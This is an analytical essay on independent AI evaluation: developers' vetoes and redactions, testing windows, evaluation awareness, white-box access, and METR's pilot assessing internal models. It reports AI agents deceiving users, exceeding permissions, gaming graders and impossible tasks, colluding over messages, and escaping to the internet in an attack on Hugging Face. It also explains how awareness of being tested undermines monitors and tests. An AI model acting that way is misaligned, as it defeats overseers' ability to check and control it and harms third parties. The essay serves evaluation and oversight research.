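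A contract can include several of these at once, and practice may be milder than the contract permits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing but commented on the draft. In response, METR clarified some wording and improved a point of method, but kept its conclusions.

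METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but Jurkovic and colleagues described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic did not block this criticism, so it was evidently not using its veto to protect its image.

The public sees only the reports that a developer doesn't veto. If a developer suppressed one review in ten, the public would see nine honest reports and conclude that the veto was harmless. An evaluator might also soften a draft to avoid a veto, without being asked. METR's good experience is therefore some evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, but not much evidence that vetoes are safe. A less prominent evaluator might find a veto harder to resist.

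Comment is much easier to defend, because developers know their own systems, and evaluators make mistakes. It can also be public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published its original review next to an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers can compare the two and judge whether the company's reply justified the changes. Publishing both versions takes very little extra work and would suit most evaluations.

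Delays to publication need tighter limits before a release than after it. For tests on released models, the EU Code allows a delay of up to 30 business days, or about six weeks. The same delay before release could keep a finding from the public until well after the launch. A developer has a good reason to withhold the instructions for a working jailbreak while it repairs the safeguard, but no comparable reason to hide that a tester found one. A demand could allow delay only for the instructions.

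What a company can redact depends on which interests the redaction process protects. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, proposes a time-limited process to protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is the loosest of these categories, since a company could apply it to nearly anything about how it trains a model. But if the company has to name a category for each redaction, it at least gives a reason that others can dispute.

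### The redacted review of November 2026

Anthropic gave METR far deeper access in the second half of 2026, and then removed much of what METR learned from its public account.

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition had a section on the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR assessed this from inside the company over eleven weeks. Its staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

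The results appeared on 5 November in two parts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, and also called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contained the evidence. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them.

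The contract let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". This hardly limited what Anthropic could redact, since nearly everything worth seeing inside a company is non-public. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR used this right in full. It printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and admitted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

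METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the public evidence for this estimate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

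A speed-up of 1.1 would barely matter and one of 2.9 would be alarming, so the published figures leave a lot to judgement. METR drew on the hidden evidence to make that judgement. It concedes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might interpret the evidence differently, but readers can't examine it.

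Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid giving other AI developers confidential details that might speed up their work. This is a better argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if the danger is that AI is progressing too fast, publishing a leading company's research methods could increase it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had acknowledged that some information, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

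In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that Anthropic had cut the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. He also read METR as implying that the unpublished case was stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR's remark about several plausible interpretations is a reason for caution.

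Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against relying on evaluators' private judgement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust evaluators to be right on hard scientific questions. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety practices, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and everybody could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

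Her first reason applies only partly to the November assessment, because much of the sensitive material was about how Anthropic makes progress, not how it keeps its models safe. Her last reason applies in full, because METR may have done excellent work on the redacted evidence, but readers have to take this on trust. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. She gives the example of her own organisation, METR, which published its methods for investigating an incident at OpenAI but not the prompts it had used.

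Even so, the public learned something from METR's work that it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic added there that a factor above two seemed plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

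Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but it left out most of the company's doubt on the point that mattered. Readers learned of the omission because an outsider had both versions and a contract that allowed it to mention the difference. If Anthropic had held a full veto over publication, readers would have learned of the omission only if Anthropic had been willing to accept the embarrassment.

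### Assurances to the evaluator

Outsiders cannot establish some facts about a model through testing. METR began asking for these facts in writing with GPT-5, using the assurance checklist that OpenAI later removed from the public report.

METR needed these answers to interpret its own results. It used an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning as evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming. The review is good evidence only if training had not taught the model to conceal things in its reasoning, and OpenAI alone knew how it had trained the model.

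So the assurance is one of the premises of the safety argument, and its exact wording matters. "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a weaker statement than "no part of training rewarded hidden reasoning", because a company might have created such a reward by accident. Readers of the GPT-5 report knew that OpenAI had given assurances but not exactly what they were. The redaction may not have affected METR's conclusions, as Sato wrote, but it made them harder for anyone else to check. It is also hard to see why the wording of a general safety assurance should be a trade secret, even if details of training should be protected.

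A written assurance is useful even if nobody verifies it, because the company has made a definite claim that staff who know better can contradict. Somebody inside the company also has to find out the answer in order to give it. But an assurance cannot cover a problem that the company has not noticed, and a careful lawyer can word it so narrowly that it is true but uninformative.

Evaluators can check a company's answers as well as collect them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it asked for similar assurances and then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month later, it assumed that OpenAI's answers were true. The eleven weeks inside Anthropic gave METR internal data to compare with the company's account, which is how the 1.97 figure became known. A demand could ask that a named senior employee sign the assurances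 and that the evaluator publish the questions and answers, with any redactions marked.

### Accounts of access to the public

In an access statement, the evaluator tells readers what it could see and do, for how long, and who could change the report. METR's list of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol, together with its note on independence, is a fairly complete example.

METR did not state when its access to GPT-5.6 Sol began or how long the tests took, although it had published a dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Readers can therefore tell that METR had unusually good access, but not whether it had enough time to use it.

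The simplest access statement is a label. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of 15 evaluation reports "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve were partnerships, and the other three all concerned models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The labels show where a developer might have had a say in the text, but not whether testing took place before or after release, or whether the developer had a veto or only a right to comment.

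In its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI also asks evaluators to explain which safeguards were switched on, how they tried to draw out the behaviour, which harness they used and how much effort they allowed. It points out that a standard harness can understate what a model can do if it lacks features that would help. This is sound advice. Because effort affects the result, a developer who wants evaluators to report it has little reason to object when they also report that the testing window limited it.

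METR also now begins some reports with a redaction summary. According to the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' other redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The November summary was more valuable because it showed that most of the key evidence had been redacted, so readers could give the conclusion less weight. Without that summary, readers would have thought the evidence was merely thin.

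Some parts of an access statement can be checked. The developer knows the dates and which versions it supplied, so it can contradict a false account, and a second evaluator who tested the same model can compare terms. An evaluator's complaint about too little time invites a reply, as METR's remarks on o3 did. Outsiders can't easily check what the developer never mentioned. An evaluator can list the documents it received but not those it didn't know existed, and it may sincerely report full access to a company's incident records even though the worst incident was never recorded.

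### AEF-1 and its adopters

Such statements would be hard to compare if each evaluator invented its own format. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) as an attempt at a common standard. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR staff helped to write it.

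The standard covers the evaluator's independence, its access and the transparency of its work. On independence, it includes a check on evaluators' employment ties to the company and requires evaluators to disclose any ownership by the company's competitors.

The Forum's September letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how to codify conditions for credible evaluation, and describes in more detail what its signatories want. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should keep "full editorial control" and disclose its methods, findings, the nature of its access and the broader terms of the work. The developer should keep non-disclosure agreements narrow enough to permit these disclosures. The letter concerns evaluators embedded in companies, but these conditions would make equal sense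 for tests run from outside.

The AI Evaluator Forum points to three early adopters. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, used AEF-1 for a mental health evaluation, METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and SecureBio used it in its published principles. All three are evaluators, which limits what adoption can achieve, because only a developer can grant access or give up a veto. A month after its report, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a contract that let OpenAI block some of its conclusions, so METR lacked full editorial control. An evaluator can refuse such terms, but it may then get no access. The standard would have more force if developers adopted it too, or if a law or a large customer required it.

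Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 gives a false impression of independence. He objects that its employment check misses people who recently left the company, once consulted for it or have a pending job offer from it. He adds that the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, is too lenient about family and friends, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His hypothetical example is an evaluator who has given his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from one of the developer's investors, and receives a lucrative job offer from the developer during the test.

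The pending job offer looks like the most serious of these gaps and the easiest to close. An evaluator's staff could declare any offer or negotiation, leave the project, and observe a waiting period before joining a company they have tested. Past employment is harder to address, because the people who understand how frontier developers work have often worked for one. Disclosure seems a better remedy there than a strict ban, which would shrink a field that is already too small.

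Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured". METR's published record doesn't fit that description well, because it includes criticism of Anthropic's reports in May and October. But the record consists of reports that developers allowed METR to publish, so it isn't enough to prove him wrong.

His remaining objection concerns future access. A developer that dislikes a report can invite another evaluator to test its next model, without breaking any contract or giving a reason. The evaluator knows this while writing, and readers cannot tell from an access statement how far it influenced the report. A longer agreement would weaken the threat. If a developer promised an evaluator access to, say, its next three major models, with publication terms fixed at the start, the evaluator could publish a harsh report on the first and still test the other two.

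## Claude Opus 4.6: the evaluator that declined to give an assessment

An evaluator can also respond to poor testing conditions by giving no verdict, as Apollo Research did in February 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

### Apollo's twelve days

Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo's first access. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less than 12 days for testing.

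Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a short statement that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the statement, Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

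Apollo said the obstacle was a lack of time and did not mention depth of access. Twelve days may be enough to run existing tests, but Apollo needed new ones that the model would mistake for real work.

Anthropic reported that the work "did not yield conclusive results" and said it still wanted to test with Apollo and others. This was fairly candid, since Anthropic could probably have left Apollo out of the card without anyone noticing. But the card's closing summary of third-party assessments lists only the British and American government institutes. The summary is accurate, because Apollo made no assessment, but someone who read only that part would not learn that another tester had found its own tests inadequate.

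Anthropic then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. According to METR's (2026) summary, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment, which drew partly on "external testing", had found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals. The UK institute's results support that claim, but Apollo says its own do not. The phrase "external testing" doesn't distinguish between the two.

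### What other testers found in a week or less

The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally, and found no case of sabotage. It also measured how well the model could tell a test from real use.

| UK institute's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
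|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations (guessing would give 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single interaction as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

The model's remarks about being tested fell by about four-fifths, but when the institute asked it directly, it recognised individual tests at least three times as often as its predecessors. Counting only the remarks would therefore have understated its evaluation awareness. The institute warned that this awareness complicated its results, and that a model might sabotage research very rarely or only when confident it would not be caught.

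The model often remarked on testing in Apollo's tests but rarely in the institute's, probably because the two organizations gave it different tasks. A low rate of such remarks in one set of tests is therefore weak evidence about the rate in another.

CAISI had a week to test the model's hacking abilities. With other US agencies, it gave the model hundreds of challenges and had it help experts with real tasks. The work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source software. These discoveries are valid whether or not the model detected that it was being tested.

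Andon Labs, an outside tester, was measuring how well the model ran a simulated vending-machine business when it came across worrying behaviour. The model colluded on prices and lied to suppliers and customers, and it took such actions more often than earlier models had. Andon had told it to do what it took to maximise profits, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic still warned its customers to be careful with such instructions. Neither Andon nor CAISI needed months to find something useful, which is a good argument for accepting modest access when nothing better is available.

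### Anthropic's testing windows

The time Anthropic gave for Opus 4.6 was in line with its earlier practice. The 2025 figures below come from miclchen's extracts from system cards and evaluators' reports.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time described |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | Access seven days before release |
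| | Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| | CAISI | One week |
| | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Anthropic described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Its own staff also worked "under time pressure" on Opus 4.6, using the model itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this kind of access to influence its own tests, but thought the risk was small in this case.

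METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the 20 in the EU Code. A few weeks earlier, it had been given the same amount of time with Claude Mythos 5.1, along with the model's visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher (METR, 2026).

For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It did not try to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties.

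METR limited its question and so avoided much of the difficulty that had stopped Apollo. A model that writes a faster training program has shown that it can do so, even if it knows it is being tested, but honest behavior in a test doesn't show that the model would be honest elsewhere.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 respected this limit, citing external testing as consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about AI research. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), was less precise. It named METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, and in the next sentence praised the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment tests. A reader could easily assume that METR had checked alignment too. A demand could prevent this by requiring developers to state what each outside evaluator tested whenever they cite that evaluator's work.

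Earlier access is possible. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release on 9 November. METR had an early snapshot, so it would still have needed to check the final version, but seven weeks might have been enough for experiments like the ones Apollo had no time to develop.

### Why evaluation awareness weakens tests

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about his work at Apollo, Hobbhahn (2025) said that models' awareness of being tested became a practical problem early that year. In perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet remarked that it might be in a test. During one long training run of an experimental OpenAI model, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. The later version often searched its files for the program that would grade it.

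Developers can't easily remove this awareness of being tested by cleaning their training data. When Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to scheme, they filtered out, at an early stage, examples that mentioned evaluation, but awareness still rose over a short training run. Hobbhahn took this as a sign that such awareness would emerge in most models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts.

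A test is less likely to reveal misbehaviour if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of the tests, an evaluator who runs 200 of them has a 98% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance falls to 33%. Running more tests would help, but if the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the problem.

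An evaluator who sees only answers cannot tell these situations apart. The chain of thought helps when the model writes down its suspicion, but a model may be suspicious without writing it down. Hobbhahn asked how much anyone could trust the other 80% of results when 20% showed awareness.

More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they take time to build. Hobbhahn described having to fit a test's invented world to the model's false beliefs. In one test, OpenAI's o4-mini did not believe in the successor that the testers had made up, so they had to change the whole setup. He also worried that any remedy might only make a model's awareness of being tested harder to see.

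METR (2026) raised a similar concern when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR could still agree that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, because Anthropic's argument relied on limits to the model's abilities and on the company's monitoring as well as on alignment tests.

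### What deeper access adds

The general argument for deeper access predates the current problem. In 2024 Casper and colleagues, including researchers from Apollo, argued that evaluators often cannot explain how a system works from its behaviour alone, and that they should check whether a model does the right thing for the right reason. Evaluation awareness makes this check urgent, because a model may do the right thing only because it thinks it is being tested.

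In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to measure how suspicion of being tested affected its behavior. When they removed the suspicion from reasoning that contained it and let the model continue, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Inserting suspicion into reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

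Since the effect appeared in both directions, the model's belief that it was in a test probably changed its behaviour. But the inserted suspicion removed only about a quarter of the covert actions, so o3 often misbehaved even with that suspicion in its reasoning. Ordinary tests could still catch some of this misbehaviour. Apollo notes that standard black-box access does not let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning in this way.

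In an experiment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two gave them a pattern associated with evaluation awareness. They then weakened that pattern while the model went through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, they did the same with patterns from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about a train arriving and a train leaving.

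Anthropic tried weakening four awareness patterns, and one had a clear effect. With it weakened, the model mentioned tests less and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to a rate above Opus 4.5's but below Sonnet 4.5's. It mainly became more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. In separate tests of blackmail, framing someone for a crime and research sabotage, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Scores on a biology test did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no sign from that test that the model was hiding its ability.

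These results have two plausible readings. The model may be somewhat less safe in real use than it appears in ordinary tests. Or, as Anthropic points out, suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse, in which case it would protect real users too. The experiment would then have disabled a useful defence and produced behaviour that few users would see.

Anthropic also tried to measure awareness that the model did not put into words. It trained a version of the model to describe activations in plain language and applied it to 50 random points in each response to the blackmail test. A response counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness, which may exaggerate the rate. The rate was very high, and still fairly high after the researchers had weakened the awareness pattern. If these figures are roughly right, the model often still suspected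 a test when it produced the near-zero result on blackmail.

Apollo reports that Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8% for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. A newer method that turns activations into text found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had said nothing. Nobody knows the true rate, so it is hard to judge either method's accuracy, but both show that counting a model's remarks can miss most of the awareness.

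A developer can also compare many checkpoints. Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in about 200 tasks across successive versions of Opus 4.6 and found eight where a later version did clearly worse. It could explain six, mostly by refusals or quirks of the tests, and thought the other two were probably harmless. It admitted that subtle, unspoken sandbagging could easily escape this check. An outsider with one or two late checkpoints could not run the check.

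The developer ran these experiments itself, except for the work on o3. In the same system card, Apollo reported that evaluation awareness had made its tests uninformative, and Anthropic described a partial remedy it had used in-house.

Apollo has since asked that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's own testers rely on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. The minimum it asks for includes the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with weaker safeguards and intermediate activations. Access to activations belongs to the deepest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues describe.

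Apollo also wants a "steerable" connection to the model, which would let evaluators weaken the model's awareness of being evaluated, as Anthropic did. This seems a modest request where the company has already built the tool. But if a demand asks only for parity with the company's internal testing, a company that does no white-box testing would not have to allow outsiders to do any. A demand should therefore combine parity with a fixed minimum.

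Apollo stands to benefit if this argument succeeds, since better access would make its work easier and more valuable. The evidence so far supports a limited version of the argument. Deeper access can reveal that a reassuring result depends partly on the model's belief that it is being tested, but it has not yet given evaluators a model that is reliably unaware of being tested.

### Declining in public

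Because Apollo declined to give an assessment, readers of the system card learned that a specialist in testing for scheming did not think its tests could settle the question in the time available. They would not have learned this from a cautious pass. The refusal also made it harder for Anthropic to cite Apollo's preliminary finding of no egregious misalignment as reassurance.

Declining to give an assessment is one honest response to weak evidence. Another is to publish the results with their limitations, as the UK institute did for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and reported that it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from general trends and some information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.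 An evaluator can reasonably give a qualified view when it has other evidence to draw on, but Apollo had only its own tests and thought they showed almost nothing.

An evaluator that refuses to give an assessment has used staff time on the model and has no finding to publish, and the developer may prefer a less demanding tester next time. Apollo wrote in May that it had been working with all the frontier developers on pre-deployment tests, so it does not seem to have lost access by refusing. A less established evaluator might lose it. The refusal had no visible effect on the release.

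The public also faces a risk that an evaluator will decline to give an assessment to avoid a quarrel when it should publish a critical one. Apollo reduced this risk by stating what it had seen and why it had stopped, and anyone demanding access should expect the same of other evaluators.

Readers knew about the refusal because Anthropic chose to publish it. So that disclosure doesn't depend on the developer, a contract could let the evaluator announce that it has declined and publish its reasons and preliminary observations, with only listed secrets redacted. The developer would have to include any evaluator that gave no assessment in its release-day list of outside evaluators, and could not cite that evaluator's work as evidence of safety.

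If an evaluator declined to give an assessment for lack of time, a rule could require the developer either to extend the test or to explain on release day why it went ahead. Letting the evaluator block the release would be harder to justify. A company might then have to hold back a harmless model because nobody had finished building the right test.

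## METR's 2026 pilot: assessing models used inside four companies

Outside evaluators had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but a company's own staff often start using a model much earlier. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites this example and reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. Delaney and colleagues think the gap has since shortened, though companies often don't disclose it. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the models already in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on a schedule unconnected with any release.

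### Dangers that exist before release

METR argued for assessing models used inside companies in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medicines because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, or an employee could misuse it. Even during training, the model might also pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of these harms.

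METR wanted companies, at a minimum, to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked them to forecast what a model would be able to do before training it, to secure the model's weights, and to tell the public how they make these decisions. It still considered testing before release crucial for preventing misuse by customers.

Delaney and colleagues add that internal models often have access to a company's code, training systems and security controls, which customers never get. Staff may also use helpful-only versions. If a model greatly speeds up AI research, its developer may prefer not to release it, because competitors would benefit too. A demand for testing "before release" would not cover a model that is never released.

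Many laws have the same gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the gap to product regulation, in which a company's duties begin when it puts a product on the market. Some of the rules the paper examines cover only external use, while others exempt research without making clear where research ends and everyday internal use begins. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats as an open question whether the EU's act covers internal use.

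California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". But developers write these reports themselves, and Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for their risk-management plans.

One practical advantage of using release as the trigger for testing is that everyone can see it happen. Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, so a demand that covers internal use depends much more on what the company tells them.

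### How the pilot worked

METR (2025) announced in its November progress report that it would assess each company as a whole, not one model at a time. The pilot's assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to the most capable internal models it had then, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast their research was progressing.

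METR combined this with its own tests: six sets of benchmark tasks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This made METR more independent, though it did not have the same freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol a month later.

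The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could leave without the public finding out before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company started the process and withdrew.

Letting companies withdraw without any announcement probably made it easier for four competitors to join an untried process. That option would be harder to defend in a routine process, because the company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to leave. A demand for access could let a company withdraw but require the evaluator to announce the withdrawal.

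### What METR concluded

METR assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the companies' agents had the means and motive to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

When METR assessed the agents' means, it found that they were doing significant engineering work inside the companies. Where progress was easy to check, they could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

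The evidence on motive came largely from real incidents. METR collected 44 cases in which agents had knowingly gone against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases came from public documents, METR's own tests, and private reports from companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

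METR gave little weight to tests that present a model with a staged temptation. Evaluation awareness undermines such tests, as Apollo found with Claude Opus 4.6. Records of what agents did during ordinary work avoid much of that problem, but only the company has them. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ask for incident records as well as access to the model.

As for opportunity, the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR's *Updates* page also lists reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems, and both reviews found weaknesses.

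METR concluded that internal agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

"Plausibly" means that METR could not rule out the danger. METR did not report that any rogue deployment had happened. But the conclusion sets an upper limit on the risk at four companies, which tests of single models had done only with heavy caveats. METR attributes this to its broad analysis and deep access.

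### How relationships affected the assessment

METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the work. The silent exit was one result. In addition, METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It nonetheless stands by its conclusions.

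Leaving out a weak and marginal claim does little harm, but the lack of comparisons probably matters more. If readers learn that monitoring varies in quality but not which company has the poor monitors, that company is under no public pressure to improve them. Because METR is candid, readers at least know in which direction any bias is likely to run.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, argues that Congress should make third-party evaluation mandatory. An evaluator with a legal right to return would have less need to please the companies it evaluates. However, METR depended on substantial effort from company staff to help design the process, and staff who are only complying with a law might help less.

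### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, came two months after METR published its findings. OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat.

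The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents with blocked tasks leave messages for one another and eventually get unauthorised internet access | Training |
| 26 June – 5 July | Agents take control of an internal software service; it fails, and OpenAI takes it offline | Internal testing |
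| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Internal testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | Internal testing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | – |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face | Response |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | Response |

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it.

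Testing the final checkpoint would have missed the research model, which had no final checkpoint because OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI (2026) first described it as a "pre-release model" and a week later explained that it was an internal prototype. An evaluator whose contract covered only models planned for release would have had no right to see it.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a more interesting case because several outside evaluators had tested it before its wide release on 9 July, the day after the first agents reached the internet. METR's warning about its cheating and the UK institute's warning about its hacking ability were both accurate. Neither warning stopped OpenAI from running the model in a flawed test environment, which evaluators of a public release would not normally inspect.

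Testing one agent at a time might also have missed what agents did once they were in contact with each other. In the period that outsiders later investigated, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Together they reached some goals that none could have reached alone.

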